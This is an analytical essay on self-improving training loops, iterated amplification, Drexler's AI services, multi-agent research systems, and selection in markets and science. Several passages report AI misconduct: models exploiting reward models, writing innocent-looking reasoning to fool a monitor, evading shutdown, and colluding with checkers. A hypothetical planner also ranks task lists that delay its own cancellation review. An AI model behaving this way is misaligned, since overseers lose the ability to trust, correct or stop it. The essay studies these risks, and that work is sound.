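The best-known loop of this kind produced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind (2017) described as "its own teacher". *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains how it worked. A neural network took a board position and returned a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move in training, the program simulated 1,600 continuations from the current position in about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation followed moves that had done well so far, or that the network rated highly and the search had seldom tried. When a simulation reached a new position, the network evaluated it, and the result updated the averages for the moves that led there. The program then favoured the moves the simulations had visited most.

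These moves were usually much stronger than the network's first suggestions. The researchers then trained the network to match the search's move probabilities and to predict each game's winner. The improved network guided the next round of search, which produced better moves to learn from.

The first network had random weights and played random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, the program beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger network then trained for 40 days. Silver and colleagues rated the results on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games:

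| Player | Elo rating |
| --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone, with no search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, with search (beat the European champion in 2015) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, with search (beat Lee Sedol in 2016) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |

Search added 2,130 points to the final network's rating, so most of the strength came from combining many evaluations. But the network alone, playing whichever move it rated most probable, was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan. By the usual rating formula, it would win more than a third of their games, even though AlphaGo Fan searched ahead on 176 graphics processors. Judging the network a harmless component because it evaluates a position once and never looks ahead would have been right on the first day of training but wrong by the fortieth.

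The loop also moved away from human play. A network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught player did, but the self-taught player beat it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero eventually favored previously unknown corner sequences.

A second team independently developed the same loop and called it expert iteration. Its paper, *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), notes that AlphaGo Zero adopted a new network only after checking that it was better than the old one, so selection happened between rounds of training as well as within them.

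### An exact rule for who won

Christiano offered AlphaGo as a model of how to increase a system's capability safely. In the exchange that MIRI published, Yudkowsky replied that AlphaGo's "crisp formal loss function" kept it on target. The network's estimates of who is winning steer the search, so an error in them could reinforce itself from one round of training to the next. This can't continue for long in Go, because the rules decide who won and training pulls the estimates towards that result.

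Yudkowsky then imagined a Go network without such a correction, which chooses somewhat better moves if it runs for longer. Someone trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, runs the second for another 200 steps, trains a third on the result, and so on. If running the original network for longer eventually stops improving its moves, the whole series stops improving too, because no step scores a game. Christiano agreed that his method can do no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He didn't see this as a strong objection, because he expected people to converge eventually on good enough answers, even when each of them has little time.

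Research is more like the second case. A laboratory can check a proof or time a training run, but it has no rule for deciding whether a research direction was worth pursuing. An exact measure is also not enough, since switching off the error checks improves training time. Go is unusual because its rule for winning is exact and covers everything the designers wanted.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

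IDA, Christiano's plan for training a model to imitate a person who works with its copies, keeps the loop but tries to do without a score. Hubinger writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a person answers a question with access to a model M. Each round then has two steps:

1. *Amplification.* The person answers questions by putting sub-questions to copies of M. This is Amp(M).
2. *Distillation.* The developers train M to imitate the answers of Amp(M).

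Suppose the first model can add up ten lines of a log. A person with ten copies of it can find the average time per step over 100 lines, and the next model learns to report that average in one pass. With copies of the new model, the person can compare two runs and ask what else differed between them, and the model after that learns to make the whole comparison alone. At each round, the developers amplify the person's ability with copies of the current model, then distil the finished answers into the next model, which produces them without the tree of workers. With a perfect imitator and unlimited training, the process would approach HCH.

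Three conditions must hold in every round. The person working with copies of the model must do better than a single copy, or the model has nothing to learn. The amplified system must not contain harmful optimization, because distillation would build it into the next model. The model must also learn to imitate the answers without picking up another aim that happens to produce them in training.

To guard against deception, Hubinger's version adds an inspection whenever the training target changes. Amp(M) checks M for deception by using tools that show what happens inside it and by trying to provoke bad behaviour. The inspections have to be frequent because a model that has become deceptive may hide it. In another version, the developers train M directly to lower the probability of catastrophe that Amp(M) assigns to M. This corrects faults earlier but brings back the incentive to fool the overseer.

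Ordinary behaviour can bring selection back into IDA. A critic imagined a person who asks several copies of a model for a plan and stops them all as soon as one plan looks good. Training the next model on these choices rewards plans that win the person over quickly, and after a few rounds the copies could be extremely good at winning people over. The critic also argued that passing an inspection is evidence only about the tasks and powers a model has at the time. A spam filter may be harmless as long as it has no control over which messages people send or receive. Each new model in IDA gets harder tasks and more options than the model that passed inspection.

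### Copies that are slightly worse

A model that imitated a person perfectly would have exactly that person's properties, and Yudkowsky agreed that this would avoid the usual dangers of training on approval. But he argued that imitating someone perfectly is harder than outperforming them. For example, a program whose games a scholar would mistake for those of Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Go master, would be harder to build than one that could beat him. An AI able to copy a person perfectly would therefore be dangerous before anyone had used it to build a safe one.

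Christiano didn't think perfect imitation was plausible either. He expected imperfect copies to make many mistakes, and wanted to arrange training so that "being a lot dumber doesn't break alignment". He thought harm came from particular kinds of optimization, so he expected a copy that lacked some of the person's ability, but had no harmful optimization of its own, to be less useful but not harmful. Amplification would have to make up for the copy's mistakes.

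Yudkowsky answered that this depends on the kind of imperfection. A copy of Christiano that had lost 5 IQ points but was otherwise identical would be nearly as safe as the original. A copy that people merely couldn't tell apart from him could still have any fault that people can't detect. Training brings a copy close to the original only by the developers' measure, so the remaining differences may not be a simple loss of ability. Christiano's claim is convincing for random mistakes, but for faults that the measure misses, it depends on his methods of oversight, as he acknowledged.

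Rare faults are especially hard to find. Yudkowsky supposed that a huge tree sends a quadrillion messages, and that a bad message could help corrupt the result at a billion of those points. A copy that inserts a bad message at one in a million of these points would send about 1,000 bad messages in a single run. The developers could compare the copy's predictions with what real people write, but each comparison would lower the odds that the copy is faithful by only about one part in a million. After a million comparisons, each requiring a day of someone's work, those odds would have fallen only by a factor of about 2.7. Yudkowsky estimated that the developers would need some 14 million comparisons. Christiano guessed that better mathematics could reduce this to a small fixed number for each bad copy, but he had not worked out a method.

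### Language models that learn from their own best answers

Published methods for training language models to reason resemble AlphaGo Zero more than IDA. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that learned from its own answers to problems in mathematics, programming and logic. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program checked the final answers and the format, and training made the answers that scored above their group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Choosing one answer in 16 supplies at most 4 bits of selection, but training ran for 10,400 steps. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

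The answers also got longer, and the model increasingly checked its work, reconsidered, and tried other approaches within a single answer. If a safety plan counts each model call as one small step, that step would therefore contain more reasoning at the end of this training than at the beginning.

DeepSeek's researchers also tried a tree search like AlphaGo's but gave it up, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). Text offers far more possible continuations than a board game, and limiting them left the model stuck in local optima. The network meant to score unfinished answers was too hard to train. Others have used search more successfully. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports that the rStar-Math system retrained a small model and its step scorer on search results for four rounds, and the model reached 90.0% on a standard mathematics test. In *DeepSearch*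 (2025), a small model trained with tree search averaged 62.95% on six mathematics tests. Longer training without search reached 62.08% but took more than twice as much computing time, so search mainly saved computing time.

DeepSeek's choice of rewards supports Yudkowsky's point about Go. The researchers did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. For helpfulness and safety they had no exact rule and had to use learned reward models, but they did so only for the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage because they found that more steps might lead to exploitation. By comparison, they trained for 10,400 steps on a checkable reward, though the stages differ in other ways too.

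### Exploits over many rounds

*Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) trained a search agent on scores from a reward model, with and without updating the reward model along the way. With the reward model frozen, the agent improved in the early rounds and then got stuck exploiting it. Retraining the reward model on data from the training loop itself reduced the problem substantially, and the paper recommended adding a small amount of carefully chosen real data in the final rounds.

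*Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) argues that a second model can't be a sufficient check, because a model and its checker tend to drift into tacit cooperation, so the selection signal has to come from outside the system. Some loops do rely on an internal check, such as the one in *SEEA-R1* (2025), where both the agent and its reward model learn from the agent's own searches. The frozen-judge experiment suggests that such retraining delays failure, while the advice to add real data suggests that it does not prevent it.

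Exploitation can grow even if nobody retrains the model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which one model repeatedly revised its work using another model's judgments. The scores could keep rising while real quality fell.

If the script keeps a lookup table of test answers, it ruins one project, but if the laboratory trains its assistants on that table, it also changes how they behave on other projects. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, describes models that expressed a desire for dictatorship and evaded shutdown after researchers trained them on harmless tasks, such as exploiting a metric for poetry. It also describes models that learned to write innocent-looking reasoning for a monitor while still cheating in their final action. MONA is meant to avoid rewarding such plans in the first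 place.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that rewrote the code of a research agent for eight days, with the language models themselves unchanged. The system kept seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the research agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. On a separate set of 38 test cases, the share in which the research agent exploited its score fell from 55% to 32%. The research agent could see one score while it worked, but the system used a separate, hidden score to decide whether to keep a rewrite, which may explain part of the improvement.

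The result is encouraging, but the fall was only from 21 cases to 12, and seven accepted rewrites are very little selection compared with thousands of training steps. The researchers work at Weco AI, which built the system. They also tested whether an improved agent was better at improving agents. After 50 steps, the three runs it directed averaged a grade of 0.780, and the three directed by the company's human-designed agent averaged 0.782. Srikanth and colleagues called the comparison inconclusive, and more runs would have cost too much.

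## Bounded AI services and the system that combines them

Each loop described so far does one kind of work, such as speeding up a program or playing Go. A laboratory that wanted AI to do everything its staff do would need many kinds of AI system and a way to divide the work among them. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler (2019) argued that such a collection could do whatever people expect of a superintelligent machine without containing one. He called the idea comprehensive AI services and offered it as an alternative to the artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, a single system that can do any intellectual task, rewrites itself and pursues goals in the world.

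### Where a translation stops

A service is a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. It is bounded if it delivers a limited result with limited resources in a limited time. Drexler's standard example is a translation program, which receives a text, returns it in another language and stops. Knowing more chemistry, history or psychology would improve its translations, but wouldn't give it another task once it finished.

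The program also doesn't have to learn while it works. Drexler imagines a brilliant expert who can no longer form long-term memories but can still solve the problem at hand. Developers can gather experience from thousands of copies of a program, train a new version centrally, test it and release it as a fixed file.

A task with a narrow subject can still be unbounded. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that even a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery. A deadline and a budget remove that justification, because a chess program with one processor and one minute to move has no use for a plan to acquire more processors. Many people who worry about powerful AI expect it to protect itself and gather resources, because these steps help with almost any long-term goal. Drexler accepts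 this for open-ended goals but thinks nearly all practical tasks have natural limits that make such steps a waste of effort.

### Services that build other services

A fixed collection of services could do only what its members can do, so Drexler includes a service that develops new ones. Suppose the laboratory wants to know which of its processors will fail soon. One service discusses the request with the staff, and another searches for an existing service that comes close to meeting it. If there is none, a design service proposes a model and the data to train it on, and other services build the model, test it and monitor it in use.

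Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a floor and AI services as tiles covering parts of it. When a request falls into a gap, a development service builds a new service to handle it. If no development service knows how, research services, which take more time and resources, work out a method. He counts a collection of services that can fill any gap as general intelligence, even though no single service can do every task.

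The same services can improve AI. AI research consists of separate tasks, such as designing networks and preparing data, and a system that does one of them can build a better successor without changing itself. Any AI able to redesign itself would have to be good at designing AI, and its owners could use that ability in their ordinary development process, where people can inspect and replace the parts. Drexler thought that putting that ability into one self-modifying agent would be harder and more dangerous, with no added benefit.

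He also argued that human oversight need not slow research much. A better algorithm has no effect until someone uses it, so people could leave most basic research to AI systems and concentrate on applications, where the work includes finding out what people want.

This is a good argument that nobody needs an agent, but it doesn't show that nobody will build one. Drexler expected that someone would unless others actively prevented it. The separation between research and applications is weaker than it sounds, because a laboratory that trains its services with a new algorithm passes any flaw in the algorithm on to all of those services.

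### Can the services count as one optimizer?

Many people in AI safety had assumed that a system of very capable rational agents would act as a single agent. Drexler thought the case for this was extremely weak. The argument draws on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it maximizes the expected value of a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. But a program that does nothing is consistent, and so is a program that acts only once, since it has no chance to contradict itself. We can therefore predict very little about what a service will do from knowing that it is rational in this sense.

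The services' separate utility functions also don't add up to a utility function for the whole, because the theorem doesn't fix their units. Suppose a speed service gives plan A a score of 3 and plan B a 0, while a safety service gives A a 0 and B a 2. Plan A has the higher total, 3 to 2. Doubling the safety service's scores doesn't change its preferences, but plan B then wins 4 to 3. Nothing about the two services determines which total is right. Separate rational agents can even settle on one outcome when another available outcome would be better for all of them, which a maximizer of their combined interests would never do.

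Services can also work against one another. Drexler proposed having several systems suggest answers while others look for faults. He thought they would find it hard to conspire if there were many of them, they had different training and information, they kept no memory of earlier rounds, and any one critic could ruin the conspiracy by reporting it. Copies of one language model meet fewer of these conditions because their training is identical.

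His most basic objection is that a client can deal with each service separately. The head of the laboratory can ask a critic about a plan without involving the service that proposed it. Modeling the two services as one agent assumes that the client cannot do this.

These arguments refute the claim that a group of rational services *must* behave as one agent. They have less bearing on whether the group optimizes strongly, because a process can narrow outcomes by one criterion and get around obstacles without having a utility function. Competition between services can even strengthen the group's optimization. If ten services compete to write the fastest data loader and the laboratory keeps the winner, it is selecting the best of ten attempts. Drexler's example of useful conflict is the generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fake images and another tries to spot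 them. Their opposed aims make the images realistic.

### Race cars and buses

Drexler also disputed the assumption that stronger optimization always makes a system more dangerous. Engineers who optimize a machine for one job remove whatever doesn't help with that job, which is why a race car can't carry a load of passengers. He expected that strongly optimizing AI services for quality and cost would likewise leave them no spare capacity for unrelated aims such as world domination.

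The argument applies to objectives that are limited in space, time and scope, and that penalize the system for the resources it uses and the side effects it causes. Developers can set the penalty for using computing power far above its market price if that keeps the system small.

Such a penalty would give the AI in Yudkowsky's pink-car task a reason to stop, whereas a satisficer's rule only permits it to stop. Raising its chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds only 0.0009 to its expected utility, so the AI does worse by continuing if the penalty for the extra work is 0.01.

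The penalty covers only what the developers thought to include. An assistant penalized for computing time but not for missing error checks still has a reason to switch off the checks. Penalizing computing time can also favour cheating, since looking up the test answers in a table takes far less computing than working them out.

Limits on each service don't impose the same limits on the collection. A company that owns a race car and a bus can both race and carry passengers, and a coordinator with ten thousand narrow services can use whichever ones its plan requires.

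### What Drexler conceded

Drexler acknowledged that services could be combined to implement any agent, including a unified, self-directed one, and he saw no sharp line between agents and other systems. He didn't claim that a system of services would be safe by default. He was concerned that agent-like behaviour might emerge unintentionally, much as evolution produced powerful agents from simpler creatures, and he called for more research on when this happens.

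Drexler thought some goal-like tendencies would still appear. Owners keep useful services running and protect them from tampering, competition drives improvements, and services that earn money get more hardware. The system as a whole therefore tends to preserve itself, improve and gather resources, although no part of it plans to. Drexler called these tendencies tropisms, the biologists' word for movements like a plant's growth towards light, and warned against mistaking them for a will. That is a fair warning, but a tropism can narrow outcomes and recover from disturbances without a will. It may therefore still matter a lot to people who would prefer a different outcome.

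Drexler expected researchers to encounter unintended interactions between services routinely, and to learn from them well before a catastrophe. This is plausible for faults that cause visible trouble, but less plausible for faults that raise the scores researchers use to judge the system.

### Ngo's dilemma

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) agreed with Drexler that AI services would probably be able to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do them all. But he argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

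Powerful services may need training that makes them hard to bound. People became generally intelligent by interacting with the world fairly freely, and Ngo thought developers might have to train AI in a similar way. Calling the resulting AI a service wouldn't limit the goals it had learned.

Many tasks are hard to divide among weak services. While writing his reply, Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how a service that understood the ideas would pass this impression to one that wrote the essay. Developers could let the parts learn their own ways of working together, but then nobody would know what each part does. If such parts still counted as services, he argued, so could the lobes of the human brain, and that wouldn't make the brain any safer.

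Ngo also expected companies to remove people from the process for the sake of efficiency. If one AI gives strategic advice and another carries it out, and a chief executive can't improve on either, the company has no reason to keep the executive. It might then merge its narrow systems into one with an unlimited goal, such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than the other threats.

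Drexler's report argues that leaders will still make strategic decisions themselves. Speed matters in missile defence and financial trading, but less in strategy, and a strategy can include prepared responses to sudden events. A system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options to choose from.

The value of that choice depends on how the list was made. Suppose a coordinator screens a million plans and shows the head of the laboratory the best eight. The screening supplies about 17 bits of selection and picking one of the eight adds at most 3, so the coordinator does most of the narrowing even though the human makes the decision. Drexler's recommendations would help. He wanted advisory systems to explain the costs, benefits and risks of options that differ in kind, which would give a person a real choice in a way that eight versions of one plan would not. He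 also wanted developers to optimize the advice for its results if the client follows it, without rewarding the system for getting the client to follow it.

### A coordinator that is never awake for long

The coordinator may be the hardest service to keep bounded. Ngo pointed out that combining services for unfamiliar tasks requires a broad understanding of the world. A coordinator would also have to carry out and monitor complicated plans, so developers would probably need to train it on very long tasks. If it came to pursue its own goal, it could use all the other services.

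Ngo guessed that Drexler would also build the coordinator from bounded services. Drexler's report supports this guess, dividing the coordinator's work into jobs such as consulting users, choosing and configuring services, supplying resources and monitoring quality, and treating each job as naturally limited. Ngo thought the real disagreement would then be about whether such a coordinator could compete with a unified one.

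Even a competitive coordinator of this kind might not solve the safety problem. Suppose the laboratory spends 30 days trying to make training faster. Once an hour, a script starts a planning service, which reads a project file, compares eight possible lists of tasks, gives the best one to the workers, adds a note to the file and stops. The service runs 720 times, for a few minutes each, and keeps no memory between runs.

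But the first line of the file is "make training faster", and every run ranks the lists by that line. If one approach fails, the workers' reports go into the file and the next run tries another. The project therefore pursues a single criterion for a month and works around obstacles. Choosing one of eight lists supplies 3 bits, so the runs could add up to 2,160 bits if every choice mattered and the gains accumulated. Dividing the coordinator has moved the long-term goal from the model to the file and the script.

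That is an improvement because people can read and edit the file and turn off the script, whereas nobody can yet reliably read or edit a goal inside a neural network. But it doesn't remove the incentives that worry people. If the file contains a note that the staff may cancel the project at Friday's review, a list of tasks that delays the review may rank highest, even though the run that chooses it will be over within minutes.

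To remove the problem, the laboratory would have to limit what carries over from one run to the next. It could end the project every week, delete the plan, and have people consider varied options before deciding whether to start another. This would considerably reduce the total selection, but a competitor whose planner ran without interruption might well finish first, which was Ngo's point.

### Paperclips by tomorrow

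Someone built the hourly loop in the laboratory on purpose. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an online essay in the form of a story, describes how such a loop could instead arise as a language model's answer to a question. The model in the story only predicts text, has no memory between questions, and can manage the equivalent of about ten seconds of coherent thought.

Its owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model returns a script of a few lines that would do the following:

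1. Ask the model for a list of ideas.
2. Ask it again, separately for each idea, for a program that carries the idea out.
3. Run all the programs.

The owner reads the script and decides not to run it. The essay then considers what might have happened if the script had run. It might have crashed or placed many orders. In the worst case, one call to the model detects that the programs aren't coordinating and writes a program to keep track of the time. Later calls add error handling and a shared database, and eventually one branch shuts down the others, though the model itself never changes or wants anything.

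The essay concludes that the danger comes from the quality of the answers, and that an agent is merely an effective way to use them. The agent can be crude because it only has to keep querying the model. Forbidding the model to call itself achieves little, since it can recommend calling a different model.

One reader objected that separating planning from acting is misleading, because people have to think while they carry out a plan. The essay's author replied that the script in the story generates its steps as it needs them. Another reader pointed out that most highly optimized results are harmless. Measuring a piece of wood with extreme precision, for example, produces only a number on paper. The author agreed that the number is harmless, but thought this was because so few things can vary in it.

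The story shows convincingly that a few lines of code can turn a passive model into something that keeps acting towards a goal. The takeover is less convincing, because it needs a long series of good decisions from calls that each have very little context, and Ought's relay of programmers showed how hard it is to keep such a series going. Even so, the script exposes a gap in the definition of a bounded service. Every answer in the story is a limited result that the model delivers with limited resources in limited time, but those limits no longer matter once someone runs the answer. A safety check on a service therefore has to cover the effects its output can have.

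### Drexler on language models

In 2023, Drexler reassessed his report in light of the progress in language models. He thought its abstract picture fitted reality quite well, although the technology was nothing like what he had anticipated. He had imagined specialized systems for specialized services, but a single general model could now translate, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that general ability makes specialists easier to create, because developers can adapt one model to many roles through further training and instructions.

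This weakens the comparison with race cars and buses, since the model that translates a text can also plan a route. The limits on a service now come mostly from its instructions, its permissions and the length of its task, which developers can change more easily than they can rebuild a bus.

Drexler also conceded that language models had weakened his argument that a unified agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services, though he didn't think they had refuted it. He acknowledged that such models can play the part of an agent with dangerous goals if someone prompts them to, and that general agents seemed more directly within reach than he had thought. He still saw no good reason to prefer general agents, but he thought people would probably develop them.

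He also expected the most versatile services to interpret people's intentions, coordinate other models, and become the functional equivalent of general agents that do what people want. He thought their advantage over a unitary agent would be that people could direct, monitor and correct them more easily. This view is close to accepting Ngo's description of the coordinator, and it makes safety depend on whether people actually direct, monitor and correct the services.

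### Lead models and their workers

Systems in which a lead model directs several worker models became common in 2025. That June, Anthropic described the one behind the research feature of its assistant, Claude. The lead model plans an approach to the user's question, saves the plan outside its limited working memory, and gives each worker a separate part of the question. The workers search in parallel and report back. The lead model then decides whether to send out more workers or write the answer. Google's Deep Research feature, released in late 2024, shows the user a research plan to edit or approve before the search begins.

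Coding systems can run for much longer. In January 2026 Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, reported an experiment in which hundreds of agents worked for almost a week on building a web browser from scratch. The company had first given all the agents equal status, but they slowed one another down and avoided difficult tasks. It then divided them into planners and workers. Planners explored the code and created tasks, which workers completed without coordinating with one another. At the end of each cycle, a judge model decided whether to continue.

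| System | Who plans | Typical length | What people decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude's research feature | The lead model | Minutes | The question |
| Google's Deep Research | The model, subject to the user's changes | Minutes | The question and the plan |
| Cursor's browser experiment | Planner models | Almost a week | The goal |

The workers in these systems closely resemble Drexler's services, since each gets a limited task, returns a result and stops. The planning is less like his account, in which people choose among strategies. Only Google's design puts a human decision between the request and the work, and that decision comes before the model has gathered any information. In Cursor's experiment, a model decided whether the project should continue, which is the decision that matters most for keeping a long project bounded.

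Cursor's coordinator was also made of limited parts, as Ngo had guessed Drexler's would be. Each cycle started afresh, and Cursor found that it still needed these restarts because agents drifted from the task when they ran for too long. This is some evidence against Ngo's worry that a divided coordinator can't compete. But by reducing drift, the limit on each planner's run also helped the project pursue its goal for longer.

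## Firms, markets and science as comparisons

Cursor divided its agents into planners and workers, much as a company divides its staff. People built large systems out of limited members long before AI models existed. Economists and other researchers have studied three such systems (firms, markets and science) closely enough to separate the members' contribution from the selector's.

### Traders who bid at random

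In a market, the parts are traders, and the selector is the rules that turn some of their offers into trades. Economists usually assume that traders try to maximize profit. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) tested how much a market depends on that effort by replacing people with programs that named random prices.

In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) recalls that the programs began when students in his course on program trading, who had written their own trading strategies, wanted to compete against one of his. He and Dhananjay Gode wrote a one-line strategy and let twelve copies of it trade, six as buyers and six as sellers. Each seller had a private cost for every unit it could sell, and each buyer had a private value for every unit it could buy. Sellers asked for a random price between their cost and $200,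 and buyers bid a random price between zero and their value. When a bid met or exceeded an asking price, the two traded at whichever price came first. The programs had no memory and did not learn, and their only constraint was that they could not trade at a loss.

Economists judge such a market by its allocative efficiency, the share of the largest possible total gain that the traders achieve. If a buyer who values a unit at $100 buys it from a seller whose cost is $40, the two gain $60 between them, whatever price they agree on.

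Markets of business students and markets of random programs that could not trade at a loss both achieved about 99% of the possible gains from trade. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, reports that the experiment covered five patterns of supply and demand. Random programs that could trade at a loss did clearly worse, and their prices never settled. Gode and Sunder, who ran the experiment, suspected a software error and spent months looking for one, but none of the many errors they found changed the result.

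The rules work because a trader's value limits its bids. If one buyer values a unit at $100 and another at $50, and each bids at random up to that value, the first outbids the second three times in four. Because the highest bid wins, units tend to go to the buyers who value them most, though no buyer is trying to bring this about.

The same reasoning gives a worst case. Suppose the best buyer values a unit at 1 and competes with a large crowd of buyers who value it at β, which is less than 1. Someone in the crowd will bid almost β, so the best buyer loses with probability β. Each such loss wastes 1 − β, which makes the expected waste

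β(1 − β),

and this is never more than a quarter. If the crowd's value is low, mistakes are costly but rare, and if it is high, they are common but cheap. The market is therefore at least 75% efficient, the figure Sunder gives for a market with binding bids and priority for the highest. Letting sellers compete as well raises the minimum to 81%.

By Yudkowsky's measure, this is a fair amount of optimization. If ten units should go to a particular ten of 20 buyers, handing them out at random has a 1 in 184,756 chance of getting it exactly right, which is about 17 bits. But the market's criterion is the traders' total gain, measured by what they would pay, so it leaves out the harm to someone who lives next to the seller's factory and breathes its smoke.

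### When random traders fail

In Gode and Sunder's markets, every trade cancelled all the other bids and offers, a rule they mentioned only in passing as a simplification. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, found that the result depends on this rule. They simulated markets of 200 random traders, 500 times with the rule and 500 times without. Efficiency averaged 91% when each trade cleared the old offers and the traders drew new ones, and 50% when the offers stayed in place and each trader had only one chance to name a price. The worst market with the rule was more efficient than the best one without it.

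Random traders achieve nearly all the possible gain because the rules let them try repeatedly. If one buyer and one seller each pick a random price between 0 and 1, the bid meets the asking price half the time, so one round achieves 50% of the possible gain on average, and five rounds achieve 97%. LiCalzi and colleagues also found that the market can reach high efficiency without clearing the offers after every trade.

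Other critics have questioned whether the restriction on losses belongs to the market or to the traders. If it is a market rule, then the result is due to the market. Gjerstad and Shachat argued in 2007 that it is part of the traders' rationality, and that the result disappears without it. Sunder thinks the restriction is so weak that it hardly differs from a market's requirement that traders pay what they owe. The distinction matters in practice for a system of AI parts, because a limit that the market enforces still holds if a part malfunctions, while a limit inside the part may not.

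Prices are less robust than efficiency. Cliff and Bruten repeated the simulations in 1997 and found that random traders produce human-like prices only if supply and demand are roughly symmetrical. A simple learning rule that adjusted each trader's profit margin after every offer was enough to produce human-like prices in many of the other cases. Efficiency also falls when several markets are linked and traders hold stocks of goods between markets.

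In asset markets, the rules can help pricing errors grow. Duffy and Ünver studied an asset that pays a dividend every period and has a known final price, so its true value falls steadily. In experiments with people, prices often climb far above the true value and then crash. Nearly random simulated traders reproduced this pattern once the researchers partly anchored their offers and made them less likely to buy over time. Ladley cautions that, because of these additions, the pattern cannot be attributed to the market's rules alone.

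### Laboratories that publish more

In science, the parts are laboratories, and the selector is whatever decides which of them get jobs, money and students. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) presents a model in which laboratories are selected by their number of publications and all the scientists are honest.

The model has 100 laboratories, which test hypotheses of which one in ten is true. Each laboratory has a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100. High effort slows it down, so that it starts a new study in any time step with probability

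1 − 0.2 · log10(e).

High effort also reduces false positives, which are results that support a false hypothesis. If a laboratory detects true hypotheses with probability W, it wrongly confirms false ones with probability

W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

Journals publish every new positive result and no new negative ones. With W fixed at 0.8, these formulas imply the following output for one laboratory over 100 time steps:

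| Effort | Studies | False-positive rate | True findings published | False findings published | Share of findings that are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75 | 63 | 5% | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 77 | 20% | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

In one model of science, a laboratory that makes the least effort publishes nearly nine times as many papers as a careful one. At every time step, the model draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws another ten, and the one with the most credit for its publications founds a new laboratory, which inherits its methods with an occasional small random change. This best-of-ten selection repeats with each generation. Laboratories started with an effort of 75, which fell to its minimum while false findings filled the journals. Effort fell because careful laboratories had fewer descendants, without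 any laboratory deciding to work less carefully.

The careless laboratories also publish more *true* findings, because the model assumes that they detect real effects as reliably as careful ones do. The damage in the model comes from the false findings, which readers cannot distinguish from the true ones.

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, having laboratories repeat one another's experiments slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it. Effort still fell to the minimum when half of all studies were repetitions, even though every repetition was published and a laboratory whose finding failed the test lost 100 times the credit it had received for it. In a simplified version of the model, careful laboratories could earn more credit on average than careless ones, but some careless laboratories escaped detection by luck and had the highest scores. Selecting the top scorer therefore favors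 methods that occasionally do extremely well, even if they do badly on average.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) tested Smaldino and McElreath's model in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*. Florian Kohrt wrote a new version from the published description, without consulting the original code. Most of the results matched, but one differed because of a coding error in the original. Laboratories were supposed to inherit their own rate of repeating other people's studies, but the program used the starting rate for all of them. In the corrected model, repetition spreads to nearly every study for a while, because careless repetitions are easy to publish, then collapses once careless new research is rewarded more. Effort still falls to its lowest level. Smaldino and McElreath accepted the error in a published correction (2023) and kept their conclusions.

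Smaldino and McElreath also looked for the effect in real research. Across 44 reviews of studies in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011, the average chance of detecting a small real effect was 24%, and it did not rise over the period despite decades of complaints. That fits the model, but it also fits researchers who knowingly choose cheap studies, as they recognize. The model also runs for far longer than the period they studied. A simulated laboratory lasts about 100 time steps, so a run of a million steps covers some 10,000 generations, while real science has had only a few since 1960. Change would be faster if scientists deliberately copied successful colleagues, but the model is better evidence about the direction of the change than about its pace.

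### Why the market does better than the journals

The market and the model of science both select without regard to what their parts intend, but they produce nearly opposite results. In the market, a buyer wins by bidding high but can't bid more than the unit is worth to it, so the bid is a noisy signal of that worth. In the model of science, a laboratory wins by publishing many papers, whether or not they are true. Smaldino and McElreath make the same comparison when they write that science has no invisible hand turning self-interest into a good collective result.

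If the selector is the problem, changing it should help. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) models funders who set a minimum standard of rigour and choose at random among the proposals that meet it. In the model, this reduced false discoveries, especially when journals also published negative results. The lottery works much like a quantilizer, since a proposal gains nothing by scoring above the minimum. But funders must be able to recognize rigour, and Smaldino and McElreath's first model assumed that nobody could do this easily.

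### Simon's watchmakers

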